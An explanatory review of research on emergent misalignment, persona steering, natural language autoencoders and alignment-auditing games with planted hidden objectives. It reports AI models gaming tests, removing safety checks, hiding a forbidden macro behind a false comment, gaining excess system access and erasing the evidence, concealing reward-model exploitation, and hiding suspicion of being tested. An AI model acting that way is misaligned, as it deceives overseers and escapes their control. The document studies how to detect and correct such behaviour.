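A developer might not ask the questions that reveal misalignment, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the toxic persona feature could serve as a warning. They finetuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples. The models began giving misaligned answers when 25 per cent of the health advice or 75 per cent of the code was bad. The feature was already noticeably more active when 5 per cent of the examples were bad and the misalignment score was still zero.

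It was also more active in a GPT-4o model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. That model scored zero on the main evaluation too, but in other tests it was more deceptive than a comparison model and more likely to remove safety checks.

The team had chosen this feature by studying models they knew to be misaligned. A developer facing a new problem would not have that advantage. When the team ranked features using only the finetuning data, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A developer could read through 100 features and notice these, but would then have to work out which of them mattered.

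### A few good examples

To correct the model that had learned from insecure code, Wang and colleagues finetuned it again, this time on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, or 140 examples, 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned, because of one ambiguous case. The paper gives the number of examples as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Finetuning on correct health advice instead worked almost as well, leaving 0.5 per cent of answers misaligned.

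Retraining on good health advice, which is unrelated to code, suppressed the wider misbehaviour but did not fully undo the habit of writing insecure code. The model retrained this way still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour had not quite returned to normal after 180 steps.

This retraining did not use the persona feature, so a developer who saw the bad answers could have collected 140 good examples and done the same without an SAE. The feature was useful for detection, and it helps to explain why so few examples were enough, since weakening a persona that training has only just strengthened should be easier than teaching new behaviour.

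The speed of the recovery may also be misleading. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. They report in the abstract that the rapid recovery also largely disappeared, although a caption still describes the model recovering soon after the change. OpenAI used different data, so length may not explain its result.

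### Misbehaviour that returns with the right cue

Dubiński and colleagues tested whether corrected models were still misaligned when a prompt resembled the bad training data, for example by telling the model to write its answer as a Python string. The table gives the share of misaligned answers to the original eight questions.

| Training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, then 10,000 good chat examples (GPT-4o) | Near 0 | 0.4% |
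| 20% insecure code mixed with 80% good chat (GPT-4o) | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching (GPT-4.1) | Near 0 | 7.1% |

Retraining afterwards worked far better than diluting the bad data, but neither removed the behaviour entirely. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7 per cent of the time to somebody bored on a fishing trip, but never to somebody bored on a road trip.

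Models trained on data containing as little as 5 per cent insecure code gave misaligned answers to prompts with a coding cue. OpenAI's persona feature had also become more active at 5 per cent, so it may have been detecting real misalignment that ordinary questions missed. However, the two studies used different data mixtures, and nobody has compared the feature with cued prompts on the same models.

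A developer can check for this only by knowing what the cue might be, which usually means knowing which training examples were bad.

### From a bad answer back to its causes

OpenAI's first method needs two versions of a model, one from before the harmful training and one from after it. It may also miss important features, because those that change most are not always those that cause the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, start instead from one model that answers the same prompt sometimes well and sometimes badly. For each answer, they estimate how much feature $i$ contributed at token $t$ of the prompt:

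$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

Here $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $a_t$ is the activation and $\bar{a}$ is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient $g_t$ describes how the loss changes with the activation, and the loss rises as the answer becomes less probable. A positive $\delta$ therefore means the feature made the answer more probable. This is the same kind of estimate as attribution patching, and it also fails where the gradient changes quickly.

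The researchers average $\delta$ over the prompt, then subtract the value for the good answer from the value for the bad one. A made-up medical question shows why the subtraction matters.

| Feature | Strength above average | Slope, bad answer | Slope, good answer | $\delta$, bad answer | $\delta$, good answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage | 4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.2 |
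| Medicine | 8 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The medicine and outrage features contributed equally to the bad answer. But the medicine feature would have contributed to any answer about medicine, and only the outrage feature favoured the bad answer over others.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing applied this to a model finetuned on inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of answers. They tested each of the top 100 features by steering. Compared with the top 100 from the earlier method, more of these features could increase or reduce misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

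The researchers also studied a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The top feature was the same in both cases. Steering a well-behaved model towards it increased misalignment by 53 per cent (presumably percentage points, since that model had shown no misalignment before) and undesirable agreement by 40 per cent. The feature is most active on long, emotional political arguments, so suppressing it permanently might also affect the model's ordinary writing about politics.

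### Steering during training

Steering a finished model means intervening every time it runs. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues, working with Anthropic, proposed a way to prevent the unwanted trait from forming. As Kaczér and colleagues describe the method, the model answers a set of questions under two instructions, one to be evil and one to be helpful. Subtracting the average activations for the helpful answers from those for the evil ones gives a persona vector, without needing an SAE.

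During finetuning, the researchers add this vector to the activations, which pushes the model towards evil, and they remove it when training ends. A simplified example shows why they add the vector rather than subtract it. Suppose the bad training answers fit best when the "evil" direction has a strength of 5, and the model starts at 0. Ordinary training changes the weights until they produce 5. If the added vector already supplies 5, training has no need to change the weights, and the strength returns to 0 when the vector is removed. If the researchers subtracted 5 instead, the weights would have to produce 10 to reach 5, and the full 10 would remain after training. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from the persona during training raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent.

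Kaczér and colleagues, who did not help develop the method, compared it with several others on a Qwen model with 7 billion weights. The most successful alternative added 5 per cent more training data, made up of harmless questions with good answers. They chose answers to which deliberately misaligned models assigned a much lower probability than a normal model did. This comparison uses only the models' outputs. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, and the second is the percentage on the subject of the training.

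| Training data | No defence | Persona vector | Selected good examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0 / 51.6 | 0.1 / 51.3 | 0.3 / 52.8 |
| Bad legal advice | 25.3 / 22.7 | 1.0 / 3.9 | 0.8 / 21.7 |
| Bad medical advice | 19.8 / 51.7 | 0.2 / 29.7 | 1.5 / 52.4 |
| Bad security advice | 26.3 / 16.8 | 1.8 / 6.2 | 1.3 / 18.2 |

The persona vector reduced general misalignment by an average of 97 per cent, and the selected examples, a simpler method, reduced it by 94 per cent. The vector also kept the model from learning much of the bad advice. The researchers count this as a drawback, because a company that sells finetuning wants the model to learn what the customer's data teaches and nothing else. The vector did leave fewer incoherent answers than the selected examples.

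Adding the persona vector failed badly in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Training on mathematics problems raised a small model's accuracy from 66 to 91 per cent. With the vector added at the strength used in the table, accuracy fell to 38 per cent, whereas adding 5 per cent good examples did no damage. The vector may have spoiled the attempts the model was supposed to learn from.

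A prompt can have a similar effect. In inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used in training Claude, developers add an instruction to each training example that makes the bad behaviour unsurprising, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant", and remove it after training. But Dubiński and colleagues found that harmless instructions, including "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", could bring the misalignment back. They did not test whether steering during training leaves similar triggers. They also warn that adding good examples, as Kaczér and colleagues recommend, is a form of the dilution that hid misalignment in their experiments.

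### Side effects of preventing a trait

In *follow up experiments on preventative steering*, a LessWrong post from September 2025, Chen and Arditi tested whether steering damages a model's other abilities. They taught a model 1,000 facts about recent events, which also made it hallucinate more. Ordinary finetuning gave 93 per cent accuracy on the new facts. Adding a hallucination vector during training brought hallucination back down to its earlier level, with 79 per cent accuracy. Steering the model after training to reach the same level of hallucination reduced accuracy to 37 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, held steady only when the steering took place during training.

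In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (November 2026), Tang, Murillo and colleagues repeated the procedure on three models and measured whether the models refused dangerous requests, which MMLU does not test. MMLU scores changed by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, but refusals changed a great deal. On one Qwen model, steering against hallucination cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3 to 4.4 per cent. The hallucination score remained at 77 per cent, so the steering affected refusals more than the trait it was meant to prevent.

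The side effect was welcome here, and it may partly have repaired damage that the training data had done to refusals. On a Llama model, however, steering against flattery raised the success rate of harmful requests from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent on one test, though another test showed a slight improvement. Each result comes from a single training run.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

One alternative to the persona account is that finetuning makes a model forget its safety training. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the normal one. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) attributes another account to Soligo and colleagues, in which general misalignment fits the data better and is more stable than a habit confined to one subject. This could be true whether or not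 general misalignment takes the form of a persona.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that existing explanations depend too heavily on interpretability tools, and asks whether the wide effect would be surprising given the original model. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), nobody can yet test the rival accounts against one another because they rely on such different models, data and training methods.

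Nadaf tested whether the relevant directions exist before the harmful training begins, as the persona account predicts. Nadaf had an untouched Qwen model read the same answers twice, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a cautious one. The differences in activations gave a small set of directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Adding these directions to the untouched model caused misalignment in up to 45.4 per cent of its answers. Removing them from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5 per cent.

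This is strong evidence of a cause, but the method has limits as a correction. The model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the experiment does not show whether the method stopped harmful behaviour from spreading beyond that advice or only stopped the model from learning the advice in the first place. Removing the directions after training, while the model ran, eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Three attempts to edit the directions out of the finished model's weights failed. In one, about 97 per cent of the persona signal remained in the directions that the edit was supposed to clear.

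One of Nadaf's results fits the persona account poorly. In Nadaf's own finetuning runs, models trained on insecure code requested for teaching gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for models trained on insecure code that nobody had requested. If models learn a malicious persona from deceptive answers, the unrequested code should have produced more misaligned answers, as it did in Betley and colleagues' original experiment.

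## Why an early Claude Opus 4.6 answered English users in Russian

While Anthropic was preparing Claude Opus 4.6 for release, early versions sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic, Spanish or another language to prompts written entirely in English. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, the researchers chose the harmful training data and then looked for its effects inside the model, but here Anthropic had to work back from the behavior to its cause. It used a new tool, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns a model's activations into English text. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes the tool and what it showed.

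### From a Russian reply to the training data

In one conversation, the user's English message mentioned vodka and the model replied in Russian. It still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", so the word was not needed to trigger the switch. The NLA's descriptions had also referred to Russian at tokens before "vodka", where activations could not depend on that word. The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker whose first language was "really" Russian.

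The team then examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish, and counted how often the descriptions mentioned each language. The descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply well before the model began writing it. They almost never mentioned other foreign languages, so the tool was not just naming languages at random.

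Since the references often appeared before any plausible cue, the researchers suspected that somebody might have translated foreign-language prompts in the finetuning data into English but left the replies in the original language. A model trained on such pairs can reduce its error only by guessing the original language from traces that survive translation, perhaps a turn of phrase or a choice of subject. The researchers later found such pairs in the training data.

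The match makes the explanation convincing, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report whether Anthropic repaired the data or whether the behaviour then stopped. Retraining an early version on corrected examples, with everything else unchanged, would have tested the cause directly.

They also did not try a simpler search. A program that identifies languages could have listed every English prompt with a reply in another language, without using the model's activations. The list would have included legitimate translation requests, which somebody would have had to filter out. The descriptions narrowed the search by pointing to translated prompts in particular.

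### Turning an activation into text and back

An NLA consists of two modified copies of the target model. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone.

The researchers prompt the verbaliser for a description and include a placeholder token in the prompt. They replace the numbers that normally represent this token with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from. It takes the description as input, and a learned linear transformation converts its last activation into an estimate of the original activation.

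If $h$ is an activation, $z$ the description that the verbaliser $V$ writes for it, and $R(z)$ the reconstructor's estimate, training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(h)}\left[\|h - R(z)\|_2^2\right]$$

The researchers report quality as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\|h - \bar{h}\|_2^2}$$

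where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means doing no better than guessing the average every time. The NLAs in the paper reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser's output is a choice of words, which has no gradient, so it learns by reinforcement learning, with the negative of the error as its reward. For the openly available models, the researchers sample several descriptions of each activation and reinforce those that score better than the others. The following invented example uses an activation of (0.6, 0.8) and an average activation of (0.8, 0.2).

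| Description | Reconstruction | Squared error | Reward compared with group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The user is a native Russian speaker" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | +0.24 |
| "The reply will be in Russian" | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.08 | +0.24 |
| "A recipe for soup" | (1, 0) | 0.80 | −0.48 |

The average activation is at a squared distance of 0.40, so each of the first two descriptions explains 1 − 0.08/0.40 = 80 per cent of the variance on this one activation. Training makes both descriptions more likely and the recipe less likely.

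The loss doesn't require readable English, so the verbaliser could use a code that people couldn't read, provided the reconstructor learned to decode it. In early experiments that began with unmodified copies of the model, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. The researchers therefore started with supervised training. They had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would need to keep track of at the end of each of a set of texts. They trained the verbaliser to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4.

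A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from changing its style too much. In simplified form, it maximises

$$-\|h - R(z)\|_2^2 - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(V \,\|\, V_0)$$

where $V_0$ is the verbaliser after the supervised stage, $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two versions' predictions for the next token, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used a $\beta$ of 0.01 for their own NLAs, which they built for a Qwen model with 8 billion weights.

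Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions for hidden codes by paraphrasing them, shuffling their paragraphs or translating them into French before reconstruction. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

The auditors worked with early versions of Opus 4.6, so it matters whether an NLA still works when the target model's weights change. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw good transfer between versions but did not study it carefully. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) tested four openly available models and found that an NLA could be reused on lightly finetuned versions, with a noticeable loss of quality only for the largest model.

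### Do the descriptions add anything to the text?

An NLA might produce impressive descriptions just by inferring the target model's input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five of their tests, which check whether descriptions contain known information.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for information that a model's activations contain but the model can't state. In a test similar to the Russian case, they gave the Qwen model English essays by writers with nine different native languages and asked it to name each writer's native language, using 32 wordings of the question. With almost every wording, Qwen answered more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essays themselves. The same was true for identifying a blog author's age and the period when a book was written.

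Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when it read the texts directly. Asking such a capable model to guess the user's native language might have produced the same hypothesis as the NLA, without anyone having to train an NLA. But somebody would first have had to think of asking about the user. An NLA can be used without choosing a question first, which is its main advantage over Activation Oracles and similar tools.

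Another test used models trained to hint at a secret word without writing it. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the descriptions contained the word at 14 to 27 per cent of positions. The verbaliser could not have copied the word from the text, but it might have guessed it from the hints.

The verbaliser also does not have to be a copy of the target model. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a verbaliser built from a Qwen model with 4 billion weights recovered the content of larger models' activations better than verbalisers matched to those models. This suggests that a good description depends on the ability to decode activations, and it weakens the idea that a model has special access to its own activations.

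### Reporting 491 when the tool returned 492

The second case from the Opus 4.6 audit concerned tool outputs, which automated tests had shown the model sometimes ignored when they were wrong or surprising. In one conversation, the user asked it to solve an arithmetic problem by running code. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, even though it had been told that users could not see the tool's output and that it must report results accurately.

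The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and later used that answer instead of the tool's result. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

They checked the account with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model was still reading the problem. Features for the earlier calculation and for the tool's result both contributed to the final answer, but those for the earlier calculation had more influence.

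The graph supports the first part of the account, that the model used its own answer, but it does not show whether the model registered a deception. The word "deception" came from the verbaliser, a language model that could have inferred it from a mismatch between the numbers. The word's absence at earlier tokens is also weak evidence, because the NLA reads only one layer.

A further experiment could rig the tool on problems the model can't solve without it. If the model ignores the tool's result because it already has an answer, it should report that result on these problems. The paper describes neither this experiment nor a correction.

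Bazzani and Mossing studied a more serious version of the problem, in which Qwen invented a result. They built 62 clerical tasks, such as looking up a status, that were impossible because a necessary tool was broken. They kept the cases in which the model reliably made up an answer without admitting it. Descriptions of activations from the invented passages included phrases such as "mock license records". The test raised false alarms on about 1 per cent of honest transcripts. But results varied so much between training runs that the researchers did not use it to compare versions of the NLA.

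### Editing a description to change the output

The reconstructor can also turn an edited description into a steering direction, which allows another kind of check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on the couplet from the earlier study of planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The first line ends in "grab it", and Opus 4.6 normally ends the second with "rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break already mentioned a rabbit.

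The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted the first result from the second to get a direction $\Delta$, and added it to the model's activation at the line break:

$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \|h\| \frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the steering strength relative to the size of the activation. The steering succeeded in about half of the samples. When it was strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Some lines were odd, though, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

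The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse" when they used the layer where the earlier study had located the plan. The NLA for Opus 4.6 may therefore have been reading a layer that was not the most important one for the rhyme.

A direction computed from the word "mouse" might make that word more likely whether or not the model had a plan. Another experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model at a single token, the bracket that closed the code. The model still answered only with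 numbers, but it gave odd ones much more often than before, and more often than when they steered it in a random direction.

The edit did not mention any particular number, so this is better evidence that the activation represented the reward and influenced the choice. However, the model's preference for even numbers depended on the size of the reward and on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

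### False details

NLA descriptions often contain confabulations. For example, the description of the rabbit couplet included someone in a white jacket who was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract the descriptions' claims about the input and check them against the text. Claims about the general theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations. For a passage on Korean historical records, the description had the right subject but named a source that was not in the passage.

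True claims were also more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens, so the researchers look for repeated themes and put little weight on a detail that appears once. On average, deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors. The share of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstructions improved.

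Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for accuracy during a short final stage of training. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text before the activation and with several possible continuations, and the verbaliser gained or lost reward depending on how accurate the description was. This made the verbaliser's claims about the text substantially more accurate. When they applied the reward throughout training instead, the verbaliser made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague. For instance, it described a passage about a Korean language programme as an announcement involving "Korean language or cultural participation".

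Longer training could also make the descriptions less useful. In the first 100 rounds, they got better at naming a plausible technique for a mathematics problem and at indicating when a book was written. Both abilities then declined, although reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may replace information an auditor needs with information that helps the reconstructor more.

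All these accuracy checks test claims about the text that the model was reading or might write next. Nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's own reasoning is true, and such claims may be wrong more or less often than claims about the text.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue that the problem is more fundamental than occasional errors, because the reconstruction score does not measure whether an explanation is true. In their example, a description includes the claims that an activation occurs on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim to find the activation. The second claim is about what the activation does, and a false claim in its place could score just as well if it led to the same reconstruction.

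In the invented table, "The user is a native Russian speaker" and "The reply will be in Russian" received the same score, although they describe different mechanisms. Real descriptions would rarely reconstruct an activation equally well, but the one that reconstructed it more closely would score better even if it were false. Counting the language names in the five conversations can't show which mechanism is right either, because the count would include both descriptions.

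The interventions are the best reply to this objection. When an edit from "reward" to "penalty" changes the target model's choice, the evidence comes from its behaviour rather than from the reconstruction score. Šekrst and Geld accept that the edited activation influences the choice, but they dispute that it is a belief about the reward, because the steering might act like a new instruction in the prompt. A developer who only wants to change the output can ignore this distinction, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether a model intended to deceive.

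Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not report a similar intervention for the language switching. They could have changed "Russian" to "French" in the descriptions, steered the model and checked the language of its reply. They could also have asked the steered model where the user was from, to tell the two mechanisms apart. The content of the answer should change if steering altered the model's belief about the user, but only the language should change if steering altered its plan for the reply. Finding the faulty data does not depend on which mechanism was at work, since the same examples could produce either.

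The two groups disagree less about how to use the tool. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also treat its descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods. But Šekrst and Geld point out that these checks are hardest where auditors most need them, as with a hidden goal or strategic deception, because no one has an independent record of what the model was doing. They propose that developers report claims about what an activation does separately from claims that only identify it, and mark the first kind as hypotheses until an intervention has tested them.

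### What auditors have done with it

Anthropic has used NLAs in several of its 2026 system cards, which report on the abilities and safety of new models. In one example from the Claude Mythos Preview card, a task prohibited macros, a kind of programming shortcut, but the model used one and added a line to its code saying that it had not. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the NLA described this line as a way to mislead the grader, a purpose the model's written output did not mention.

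Bazzani and Mossing describe two more examples. Mossing helped develop the original NLAs. In the first example, an early version of Mythos Preview found a way to get more access to a computer system than it was supposed to have, then removed the evidence. The NLA's output described the removal as an attempt to avoid detection. In the second, researchers used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to look for cases where the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned.

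In the Opus 4.6 audit, the NLA also suggested that the model sometimes suspected it was being tested without saying so. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the tool's public announcement, reports signs of such suspicion in 16 per cent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding and on 26 per cent of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. They appeared in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations.

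These percentages depend on how the researchers counted. They read 50 randomly chosen tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if even one description referred to an evaluation. If $p$ is the chance that a single description does so, and the descriptions are independent, the share of transcripts counted is

$$1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

If $p$ is only 0.6 per cent, the result is 26 per cent. In practice, the references probably cluster in certain transcripts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare tests or conditions, because it does not show how strongly a model suspects anything.

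As expected, steering the model towards a representation of being tested raised the measure, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting the prompts to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial-looking prompts would respond in the same way, even if it had nothing to do with a belief about being tested.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that asking the model afterwards whether it was in a test, though simpler, might prompt inferences it had not made earlier, and that a deceptive model could lie. They accept that a linear probe might avoid both problems, and it would need far less compute. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so applying it to every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

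The need for such a method is growing. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic's interpretability team has therefore turned towards monitoring unwritten reasoning and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

Reading only a sample of tokens can miss even what a model states openly. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the model's responses revealed its suspicion of a test more often than the NLA did. The remarks expressing that suspicion were a small part of responses thousands of tokens long, and even the NLA's descriptions of adjacent tokens did not mention it.

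## Finding an objective planted in a model

Auditors can check an NLA's descriptions of a model's hidden goal against an independent record only if researchers planted the goal themselves. In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a particular fault, and other people investigate the model without knowing what the fault is. The first team can then mark the investigators' reports right or wrong and measure how often a given tool leads to the right answer.

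### A model trained to exploit its grader

Developers train chat models partly with a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. Reward models make mistakes, which a chat model can learn to exploit during training. In March 2025, Samuel Marks, who had also led the work on SHIFT, and colleagues at Anthropic published an auditing game using a model they had trained to exploit these mistakes and hide that it was doing so.

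Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later reused the game, describe the target as a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku with two stages of special training. In the first, its general training text included invented documents about a fictitious University of Oxford paper. The paper listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences without revealing that it was doing so.

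An auditor who notices chocolate in an omelette recipe has found one symptom. To win the game, the auditor has to work out that this and the other symptoms all occur because the model has learned what reward models favour and acts accordingly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this task depended crucially on access to the training data. Conversation could also help if the auditor kept the model out of the assistant role, in which it had learned to conceal its habits. Marks's team did this by having the model write the user's next message or continue raw text with no chat format. SAEs also helped, because features for reward-model biases were often active at the token that opens the assistant's reply.

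### Agents play the same game

Expert auditors are scarce and differ in skill. An agent can repeat an audit from scratch as often as the researchers like, which a person can't do after learning the planted objective. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, introduced an agent that could talk to the target model, search its training data and inspect its features. In one investigation, the agent suspected from the features that the target recommended bottled water too often, and confirmed this by asking it questions.

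A single agent solved the game 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. This is a smaller gain than it may seem. If attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of four succeeded would already be

$$1 - (1 - 0.13)^4 \approx 43\%$$

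Many agents should do better than four, unless they often get stuck on the same wrong idea or the correct finding is lost when their results are combined.

Anthropic also developed and tested the agent on the same game, so both rates may be too high. The agents sometimes lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so they are an imperfect guide to which tools would help a human auditor.

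The agents succeeded mainly by using interpretability tools and by searching the training data by meaning, and these two methods may have been similar. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the target model's own data, but failed with one whose training text lacked the invented documents. The SAE may therefore have been a complicated way to search for those documents. A developer who has the data could search it directly.

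### Naming the objective without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an NLA could do more. They trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that excluded the invented documents, and gave both to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it lacked information about the original game. They varied how much of the target's training data the agent could search.

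| Data the agent could search | Effect of adding the NLA | Effect of adding the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Agents could now identify the objective | No reliable gain |
| General training text only | No benefit, since search alone did well | No reliable gain |
| All the training data | Higher success rate | No reliable gain |

In a typical success without any data, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate and ran the NLA over the reply. The NLA described the behaviour as a case of "known reward model biases" or something similar. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of habits the agents found, so it helped mainly with the explanation.

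Agents that could search only the general text did better than those that could search everything. The agents with access to everything expected the fault to come from the later training and mostly looked there. Those with only the general text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, so a plain search was enough when an agent looked in the right place.

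The results without data are more impressive, but the set-up probably made them easier to achieve. The NLA started as a copy of the target model, so its weights already reflected the Oxford paper, even though its own training text never mentioned it. This is fair, because Anthropic would start the same way when auditing a real model. But the invented documents had also given the target model a ready-made concept of reward-model bias. A model that had learned to exploit its grader by trial and error might have no such concept for an NLA to put into words.

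The researchers also knew which layer to read. They chose one just before the middle of the model, where Lindsey and colleagues had already found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned particular biases but never reward models. An auditor facing an unknown fault would have to try several layers or happen to pick the right one.

The grading may have helped as well. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports using rules that the researchers had adjusted until its grades agreed with their own on 22 reports. They had added a rule giving credit for evidence from the model's activations, because the earlier rules undervalued it. This rule is reasonable, but it favours agents with tools that read activations. But agents with the SAE could have benefited from it too, and they did not improve.

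### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

Results from one model with a planted objective may not hold for others. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore planted 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version secretly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, another invents citations about AI safety, and another becomes steadily more cheerful as a conversation goes on.

The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it (mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones) or on 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the researchers also trained them not to. One method used replies rewritten to remove the confessions. The other also penalised the original confessions, and produced models whose planted behaviours were harder to detect. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of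 planting and two ways of concealing them gave 56 models.

The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per run, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. This standard is lenient because a developer given this list would still have to work out which guess to believe.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
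|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Supplying the first words of the reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three tools without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The helper wrote many varied prompts for the tool and returned all the results at once. None of the three best tools reads activations, but they need more control over the model's input than a public chat window allows.

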